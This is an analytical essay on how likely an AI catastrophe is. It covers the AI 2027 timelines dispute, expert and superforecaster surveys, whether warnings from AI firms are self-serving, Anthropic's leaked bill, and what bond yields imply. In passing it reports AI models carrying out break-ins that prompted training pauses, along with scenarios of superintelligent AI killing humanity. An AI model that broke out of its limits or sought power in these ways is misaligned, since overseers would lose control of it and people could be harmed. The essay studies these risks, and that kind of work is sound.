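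This reply doesn't refute Cowen's remark about pessimism. Adding detail to a story of disaster can make it more convincing, even though each detail makes that exact story less likely. This is a reason to be wary when a detailed scenario seems convincing, but it doesn't show how probable a catastrophe is.

### The AI 2027 dispute

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Whether the AI then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. One of the scenario's research supplements used a simulation to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

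A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal took this simulation apart. As titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, explained, one of its two methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. The forecasters put about 40 percent of their probability on a version in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

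4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon doubles infinitely many times within 45 months, so it becomes infinite at that point whatever its starting length. In Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on the computers they design, infinitely many doublings similarly fit into four years. According to titotal, AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the job required a horizon of a trillion years.

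The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If each took 5 percent less time instead, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months. Yet the original simulation used exactly 10 percent in every run. As titotal conceded, a curve like this can be a fair approximation over a few years, but its shape needs evidence, and titotal found very little. One of the forecasters' arguments even counted against that shape. They noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training, but that would make progress look faster than it was.

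The forecasters dropped this argument, promised other corrections and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen said the episode vindicated his demand for peer review and formal modelling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, could not see how it showed that *AI 2027* belonged in a journal. The public criticism did work, and it took less than three months, which is quick by journal standards. But it came after the story had spread, and few readers of a story will go through its code. Even those who do can miss a lot. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had run the simulation and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but had missed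 how strange the curve was and several of the other faults. A referee as patient as titotal would have been useful before publication.

The forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mainly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. A few months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, the project estimated that real progress had run at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the story. The group was grading itself on measures it had chosen, but the result suggests that a forecast can be fairly close even when the model behind it is poor. titotal had removed a reason to believe the forecast but had not shown that it was false. The simulation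 also did not cover whether a superhuman coder would kill anyone.

### What forecasters say

Since nobody has a tested model of the catastrophe, researchers have asked people to judge how likely it is. The most elaborate early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they debated and wrote out their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

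The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, killing more than a tenth of humanity, at about 2 percent, and the median domain expert put it at about 12 percent. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38 percent and 3 percent, respectively.

Months of debate hardly brought the two groups together. One superforecaster recalled that the discussion became unproductive after a couple of weeks, partly because the organisers had spread it over 59 questions. He thought that perhaps half of the disagreement about AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century, and that many superforecasters saw the recent progress as another round of hype. The forecasts give this some support, since the superforecasters' median probability of extinction more than quadrupled, to 1 percent, when they assumed that AI would match people's general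 abilities by 2070. Some participants were also careless. One participant remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, deals with this by asking for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress, much as economists gave separate growth forecasts. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament. The median expert gave these probabilities:

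| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If one person held all three of the forecasts for rapid progress, their hazard rate would be roughly 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year after that. Each of these figures assumes a particular pace of progress, so the overall probability also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gives rapid progress a one-in-five chance, and otherwise expects slow progress, would put the overall probability by 2100 at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent.

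Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30 percent under slow progress.

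The 12 percent from 2022 came from different experts answering a different question, so comparing it with these figures shows very little about whether experts have become less worried.

### Why the numbers are hard to trust

If a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because there is no series of similar cases. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 2 percent will have given that outcome a probability of 98 percent, and one who said 12 percent will have given it 88 percent. An observer who trusted both equally at first should then give the first about a 53 percent chance of being right. Waiting until 2100 would therefore barely help to choose between the superforecasters and the experts, unless the catastrophe happened.

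Extinction raises a further problem, because it would leave nobody to score the forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, charges a forecaster the square of the difference between the probability they stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 10 percent chance, and who states a probability p, expects a penalty of

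0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p².

The expected penalty is smallest when p is 0.1, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1 does best by reporting it. After extinction, nobody would be left to impose the first part of the penalty. The second part is smallest when p is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would report zero whatever they believed.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers on the tournament asked members of the public about extinction, they varied whether people answered in percentages or odds and which examples people saw first. The median answer fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of about 750,000, so the survey is almost no guide to what the public believes.

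Experts' estimates can also be inconsistent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent on one question and 10 percent on a narrower one, which specified that humans had failed to control AI. A catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. The AI Futures Project notes that the same survey's median date for human-level AI was 2047 when defined as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when defined as machines that could do every job. A job is made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about either question.

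The choice of respondents also matters. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. Perhaps people who already feared AI were more likely to become experts on its risks, or to agree to take part. Or the experts may have studied the arguments and found them good. The attendance figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do mean that the experts' median is not the median of everyone who understands AI.

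### Partial remedies

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-range questions, makes it possible to score forecasters without waiting to see what happens. Forecasters also predict another group's median answer, and they score better the closer they come to it. If they expect the other group to be careful and honest, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth. People who are good at predicting the other group's answer also tend to be good at forecasting near-term events, but nobody knows whether the same holds for events decades away.

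The method does not correct mistakes that everyone shares. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5 percent. A forecaster who expected others to stay near that figure could score well by staying near it too. The superforecasters who scored in the top fifth on predicting others gave extinction from AI a median probability of 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. They may have judged the risk better, or they may have better predicted how sceptical everyone else was.

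Asking people to predict other people's answers can also confuse those who report the results. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel first reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been asked to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario was closest to reality. An expert who was certain that 23 percent would choose the rapid scenario and a majority would choose another would answer 23 percent, despite seeing no chance that the rapid scenario would be the top choice. After readers, including titotal, pointed this out, the institute that runs the panel corrected the report, which now describes the figure as an expected share of the panel.

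A more direct remedy is to score people on AI questions that will be resolved within a year or two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did this for 421 people who answered an online survey around the start of 2025. The respondents were self-selected and unusually worried. Three-quarters of them gave a more than 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

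| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
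| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were good at predicting test scores and worse at predicting events outside the tests. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. One such event doesn't refute a 30 percent forecast, but many forecasters' written reasons show that they had not expected AI to give novices meaningful help. Of the survey's questions, this one comes close to an actual route to mass death.

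In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which came out a few months after the tournament ended, seems to have cost about $60 million. This counts against the superforecasters, but early results tend to make people who expected less progress look worse, because only forecasts of too little progress can be proved wrong before their date arrives.

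Forecasters' accuracy over one year is also little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

Even a well-drafted forecasting question can resolve in a way that seems to defeat its purpose. In the survey's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

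When these forecasters have been wrong about AI's abilities and sales, they have mostly guessed too low, which is some reason to think rapid progress is more likely than they estimated. The panel's median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. But correctly predicting revenue or test scores does not show that a forecaster knows how likely rapidly advancing AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, and no question settled so far has tested that.

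## Do the people who warn of catastrophe gain from being believed?

People tend to judge the forecaster when they cannot check the forecast, and some of the loudest warnings about AI come from companies that sell it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the suspicion that these warnings serve the companies' interests. The warnings may advertise the product, since software that could outwit humanity should also be able to handle routine business tasks. They may distract the public from harm that AI already does. Or they may help the companies win rules that shut out rivals.

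These motives would lead a company to behave differently. If it wanted only publicity, it would talk about danger and resist any rule that cost it money. If it wanted a distraction, it would try to keep lawmakers' attention away from present harms. If it wanted to shut out rivals, it would ask for rules that hurt them more than itself.

That last strategy is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. It can work because many compliance costs are fixed. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20 percent. Rules can favor large firms in this way even if nobody plans it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence itself for decisions that leave the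 industry more consolidated.

The economist Bruce Yandle called the alliance behind such rules "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed the legal shops on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits did not affect whether drinking was harmful, but they were a good reason to read the law closely, since bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but oppose one that also had the sheriff search for illegal stills.

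### When is a warning evidence?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is a sacrifice that someone would not make unless they believed what it implies.

A warning is evidence of danger only if firms are more likely to give it when a technology is dangerous. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 50 are dangerous, so an observer who knows nothing else gives each a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose firms issue warnings for 80 percent of the dangerous technologies and 80 percent of the safe ones. They will warn about 40 dangerous technologies and 760 safe ones. Since 40 out of 800 is still 5 percent, the warnings give the observer no evidence of danger.

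Now suppose that a senior engineer resigns in protest over 50 percent of the dangerous technologies and 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 25 resignations over dangerous technologies and 95 over safe ones, so an observer who sees a resignation should raise the probability of danger to 25/120, or about 21 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds. The odds of danger start at 1 to 19, and a resignation is five times as likely if the technology is dangerous, so the odds rise to 5 to 19.

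However, engineers resign because of what they believe, and they can be wrong. Suppose a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real, and engineers come to believe in it 60 percent of the time when it is real and 40 percent of the time when it is not. Suppose also that half of the believers resign, compared with a tenth of the others. A resignation then raises the probability that the engineer believes in the danger from 41 percent to about 78 percent, but it raises the probability that the danger is real only from 5 percent to about 6.4 percent. Even an act that requires great sacrifice is mainly evidence of sincerity, unless the people who take it are good judges of the danger.

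### The warnings of September 2026

On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two of Coxon's colleagues then backed him in public, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are.

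The timing made people suspicious because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own share sale at more than $1 trillion. According to the Clark Center Forum, investors' main worry by then was that AI companies were overvalued. A company selling shares in such a market would like buyers to believe that its technology is extremely powerful.

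It is less obvious that a warning of extinction would help an AI company. Suppose an investor would pay $100 for a share, then comes to believe there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, which would make the share worthless. If nothing else changes, the share is now worth $90 to that investor. To bring it back to $100, the warning would also have to persuade them that the company will earn about 11 percent more if everyone survives. The warning could therefore work as advertising, but it would also have to make up for any loss of customers, staff and political goodwill.

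Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all seem to mean what they say. Coxon's resignation is especially hard to explain as a sales pitch. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, and Coxon accused his employer of acting irresponsibly a few weeks before its planned sale. Hubinger and Marks gave up less, since they kept their jobs, but few companies would want their staff to tell investors that the company had no plan for its product's worst failure.

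It is harder to tell how much the people who warn of catastrophe know. They are experts on how AI models behave, which matters a great deal for the argument about loss of control. But many routes to extinction also depend on biology, weapons or politics. Benthall (2026) points out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that other sciences have to establish whether anyone could build a virus that kills everybody.

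Sincere people can also share a mistake, and the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks this has happened at the AI companies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of product, agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools. He believes Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue, and guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence rather than greed. If he is right about the revenue, the companies are giving up safety for something other than profit, which a cynical business would not do.

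The companies' conduct gives a more mixed signal than Coxon's. Both paused some training while they investigated break-ins by their models, according to Nolan, but OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found the essay's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back.

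David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This amounts to a test of sincerity, because a company that did so would be sending a very costly signal. But a company that carries on may be just as frightened if it expects less careful rivals to take its place. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic's staff. The belief would also be convenient for a company, since it would let the company keep building however great the danger.

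### Alexander's reply

Alexander published his defence in mid-October. He helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check the three reasons he gives for calling the charges false.

One is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. He also cites Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and several people who left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

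A corporate plot can't easily explain why so many people who don't work for the companies are afraid. But Alexander's comparison between outsiders and company staff is less exact than he makes it sound, because he offers no similar survey of staff, and Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The people who leave and raise the alarm are also a selected group, since someone who quits after deciding that the danger is exaggerated has less reason to announce it. Outsiders can have interests too. Charities that work on AI risk depend on donors who fear it, and Benthall, who is developing software for designing institutions to govern AI, admits that he may benefit from the fear. The number of worried researchers is also weaker evidence if many of them were persuaded by the same few books, because their judgments are then not independent.

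Alexander next argues that the companies' leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* account in which Page Hedley, a policy adviser Amodei had hired, presented a plan that year to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

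This record rules out that Amodei invented his fear to sell shares in 2026. It doesn't show why he chose to warn more loudly that year, though the break-ins over the summer are an obvious reason. It also covers only his belief that AI is dangerous, which he already held when it earned him nothing. His belief that Anthropic should build it anyway is worth a great deal to him. If Hedley's memory is accurate, other leaders in the industry cared much less about safety from the start.

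Alexander also argues, with good reason, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that describes its product as a possible cause of human extinction invites boycotts, lawsuits and laws that it cannot control. It gains little protection in return, because the cost of computing power already keeps most rivals away from the frontier. The companies may want common rules simply because each would find it easier to be careful if its rivals had to be careful too.

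But companies sometimes try foolish schemes, and they can exploit a fear they didn't start. Once the public is frightened and Congress is preparing to act, any large AI company has a strong interest in helping to write the law.

### The bill that leaked

The day after Alexander's post, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the company's name appears nowhere in the 37 pages. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, soon acknowledged the draft and described it as a translation of ideas from the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June. On several points the bill is weaker than the framework:

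| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government standards, perhaps licences, and funding that does not depend on one developer | Evaluators certify themselves, and the developer may pay them |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A range of options, from direct orders by an agency to lawsuits | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court that the risk is imminent |
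| State laws on AI catastrophes | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let a court block a model only for a risk that reached the thresholds of death and damage in California's SB 53. The first order would last 45 days, and the judge would have to consider its harm to the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

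Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress from different parties had introduced in July. He prefers Anthropic's provisions on company security and on AI that does AI research, but finds the draft much weaker overall. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of this in its own framework, calling it "evaluator shopping".

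Sacks made the opposite complaint, that the bill was too broad. It counts a model as "frontier" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He expected this threshold to eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the leading models use about 100 times as much computation. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

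A rough calculation supports Sacks on the number. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. That cost will fall as chips improve, so a fixed compute threshold will cover more firms every year.

But a developer's finances also count. The June framework would exempt any developer that neither earns more than $500 million a year from AI nor spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft has two tiers and its own $500 million revenue test, and Rijo says the main duties, such as publishing safety plans and paying for outside evaluation, fall on the biggest laboratories. Such a law would be a poor way to keep start-ups out, because Anthropic and a handful of its largest competitors would bear the main costs.

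The draft would also favour incumbents by protecting them from stricter regulation. Anthropic and its largest rivals would have lenient evaluators, a government that struggled to stop their models, and no state safety rules on the subjects the bill covered. This also counts as regulatory capture, but a company that exaggerated the danger to obtain harsh rules would instead have asked for a licensing system that only the largest companies could afford. The draft also doesn't look like an attempt to distract Congress from present harms, since it leaves state laws on child safety and civil rights alone.

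Anthropic has given some innocent explanations. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino said that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress would not pass a law unless it also limited regulation. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes) reports that Amodei later said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. Hashim accepts that the federal government had treated the company capriciously, which would give it an honest reason to fear a regulator with wide powers.

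Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of AI very seriously, still thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. That seems at least partly right, because the draft is easier to explain if commercial interest affects what Anthropic asks for, even when its leaders are sincere about the danger. The draft is therefore a reason to examine the company's proposals clause by clause.

### Who gains from denying the danger?

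People who play down the risk also have interests. Sacks, who told CBS News the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), invests in technology companies for a living. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is not worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

If a safety law reduced the value of a $2 trillion company by 1 percent, its owners would lose $20 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying. In 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Anyone who argues that the industry profits from fear has to explain why some of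 its richest members spend so much to prevent the laws that fear might produce.

The cheap-talk argument applies to denials too. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, the investor's reassurance should leave a 5 percent estimate at 5 percent. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as a warning from an engineer who gives up shares to make it, or reassurance from someone whose income depends on people fearing AI. Many people in the argument have no large stake in either answer, and they disagree too. Newport, who says he has no formal connection to Silicon Valley, doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. Bengio, who has no major AI company to promote, fears a catastrophe.

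## Do market prices and private bets show that anyone expects catastrophe?

People can say they expect catastrophe without acting on it, so economists prefer to look at what people do with their money. Some investors lend for thirty years, which would be strange on ordinary terms if they expected the world to end in ten. If enough of them expected that, long-term interest rates should be unusually high. Rates should also be high if investors expect AI to make everyone rich. High rates are therefore hard to interpret, but several economists have argued that low rates count against both predictions.

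### Why doom and boom both raise interest rates

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend $100 today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r (the return after inflation). They might spend it because they are impatient, because they may not be alive next year to use the repayment, or because they may be much richer by then, so an extra $100 would matter less. The stronger these reasons are, the higher the rate borrowers must offer to find willing lenders.

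To put this in symbols, let u′(c) be the value of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes c. Let ρ be impatience and δ the yearly hazard rate of extinction. People are content with what they lend when

u′(c₀) = (1 + r)(1 − δ)u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ).

The left side is the value of a dollar spent today. The right side is the value of the 1 + r dollars that come back next year, reduced for impatience and for the chance that there is no next year. Economists often assume that u′(c) = c^(−γ), where γ is risk aversion, a number for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If consumption grows at a rate g, the equation becomes

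1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ),

which for small numbers is roughly r = ρ + δ + γg.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear bad years. In a simple model the full formula is

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. With γ at 2, the last term is only 0.08 percentage points if σ is 2 points, but it is 2 points if σ is 10.

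In an economy with impatience of 1 percent, γ of 1, growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent, ignoring uncertainty. Suppose everyone comes to believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing humanity within ten years. A 90 percent chance of surviving ten years implies a yearly hazard of −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05 percent, so the ten-year rate rises to about 4.05 percent. If people instead expected growth of 5 percent a year, the rate would rise to 6 percent. With growth of 30 percent, it would be about 31 percent.

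Interest rates are thus a much better gauge of an expected economic boom than of a moderate risk of extinction. They are an even weaker gauge of that risk over longer horizons, because a 10 percent chance of extinction spread over thirty years adds only 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year rate.

### The argument from low rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in an online post in January 2023. Real interest rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low at the time, so the three concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly wrong.

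Chow and colleagues turned the post into a paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It considers two extreme cases: AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, and AI that causes human extinction. To test the link between growth and interest rates, they used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, whose yields measure real rates directly. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The results were similar when they combined ordinary bonds with professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

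They acknowledge that the pattern across the four countries is only a correlation and that the data points are not independent. The evidence also comes from economies that grew at ordinary speeds, so applying it to 30 percent growth means extrapolating far beyond the data. Nobody can run a similar test for extinction. The closest evidence is on how people save when they expect to die sooner, but those people may still save for their children, who would also die in an extinction.

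*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called a one-year real interest rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with the arrival within 20 years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. But someone who expects AGI in 2040 has no reason to demand extra interest on a loan that ends in 2024. The paper's thirty-year rate, 1.6 percent, is better evidence. A 50 percent chance of extinction within thirty years should add 2.3 percentage points to that rate, which is more than the entire rate. A 10 percent chance should add only 0.35 points, which is too small to detect because no one knows the other terms in the formula well enough. So low rates in 2023 were evidence that investors did not think doom was likely, but they were hardly evidence against the 5 or 10 percent chance that the median AI researcher gave in surveys.

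Halperin now makes a modest claim. In a March 2026 interview (Beckworth 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*), he said that the thirty-year real rate was 2.75 percent, its highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this ruled out only the most extreme scenario on a short horizon, and that even a rise in growth to 5 percent would be hard to detect in interest rates. He and his co-authors revised their paper again in June 2026. They still hold that fast growth and extinction risk would both raise rates, but their appendix describes models in which people expect faster growth and rates stay flat or fall.

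One such exception is growth that brings new goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant only more of the same meals and clothes, an extra dollar would matter less each year. But if AI leads to a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a life, people may want more money later, when they can buy that treatment.

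### Rates are no longer low

Real yields, on which the 2023 argument rested, have since risen. The thirty-year real yield averaged 2.58 percent in December 2025 and 2.66 percent in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). By August it was around 3 percent, near an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, up 1.06 points in a year (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

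The formula predicts almost exactly that increase if every investor saw no danger a year earlier and now believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a slightly higher figure. But the increase has much more ordinary explanations, so it doesn't show that investors now agree with him.

Government borrowing can raise long-term interest rates even if nobody expects catastrophe. In October, 80 percent of a Clark Center panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise in long-term yields (Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026). Companies are borrowing heavily too. Robertson reports that technology giants such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025. They are borrowing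 to build data centres, which pushes up rates whether or not their lenders expect catastrophe.

Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in bond yields is due to AI. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of it to AI, mostly because investors expected faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) cites a measure on which stronger growth expectations were the main cause. The economist Robin Brooks blames public debt instead. If AI had pushed yields up, they should have come down when AI shares fell sharply in early November, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found essentially no effect. A single week is weak evidence, though, and in October investors had moved some money into bonds when AI shares fell.

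Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, looked at a longer period. They studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. They added up the changes in the rate within three-day windows around important news, up to the end of 2025. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. Around AI news, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the model used to estimate it. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

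### What happens when a new model comes out

Yields on US government bonds have tended to fall around major AI releases, which is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts if AI is bringing either an economic boom or a catastrophe closer. Andrews and Farboodi discovered this pattern in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which they revised in July 2026 with more data. They looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. On average, yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model, and lasted for about six weeks afterwards.

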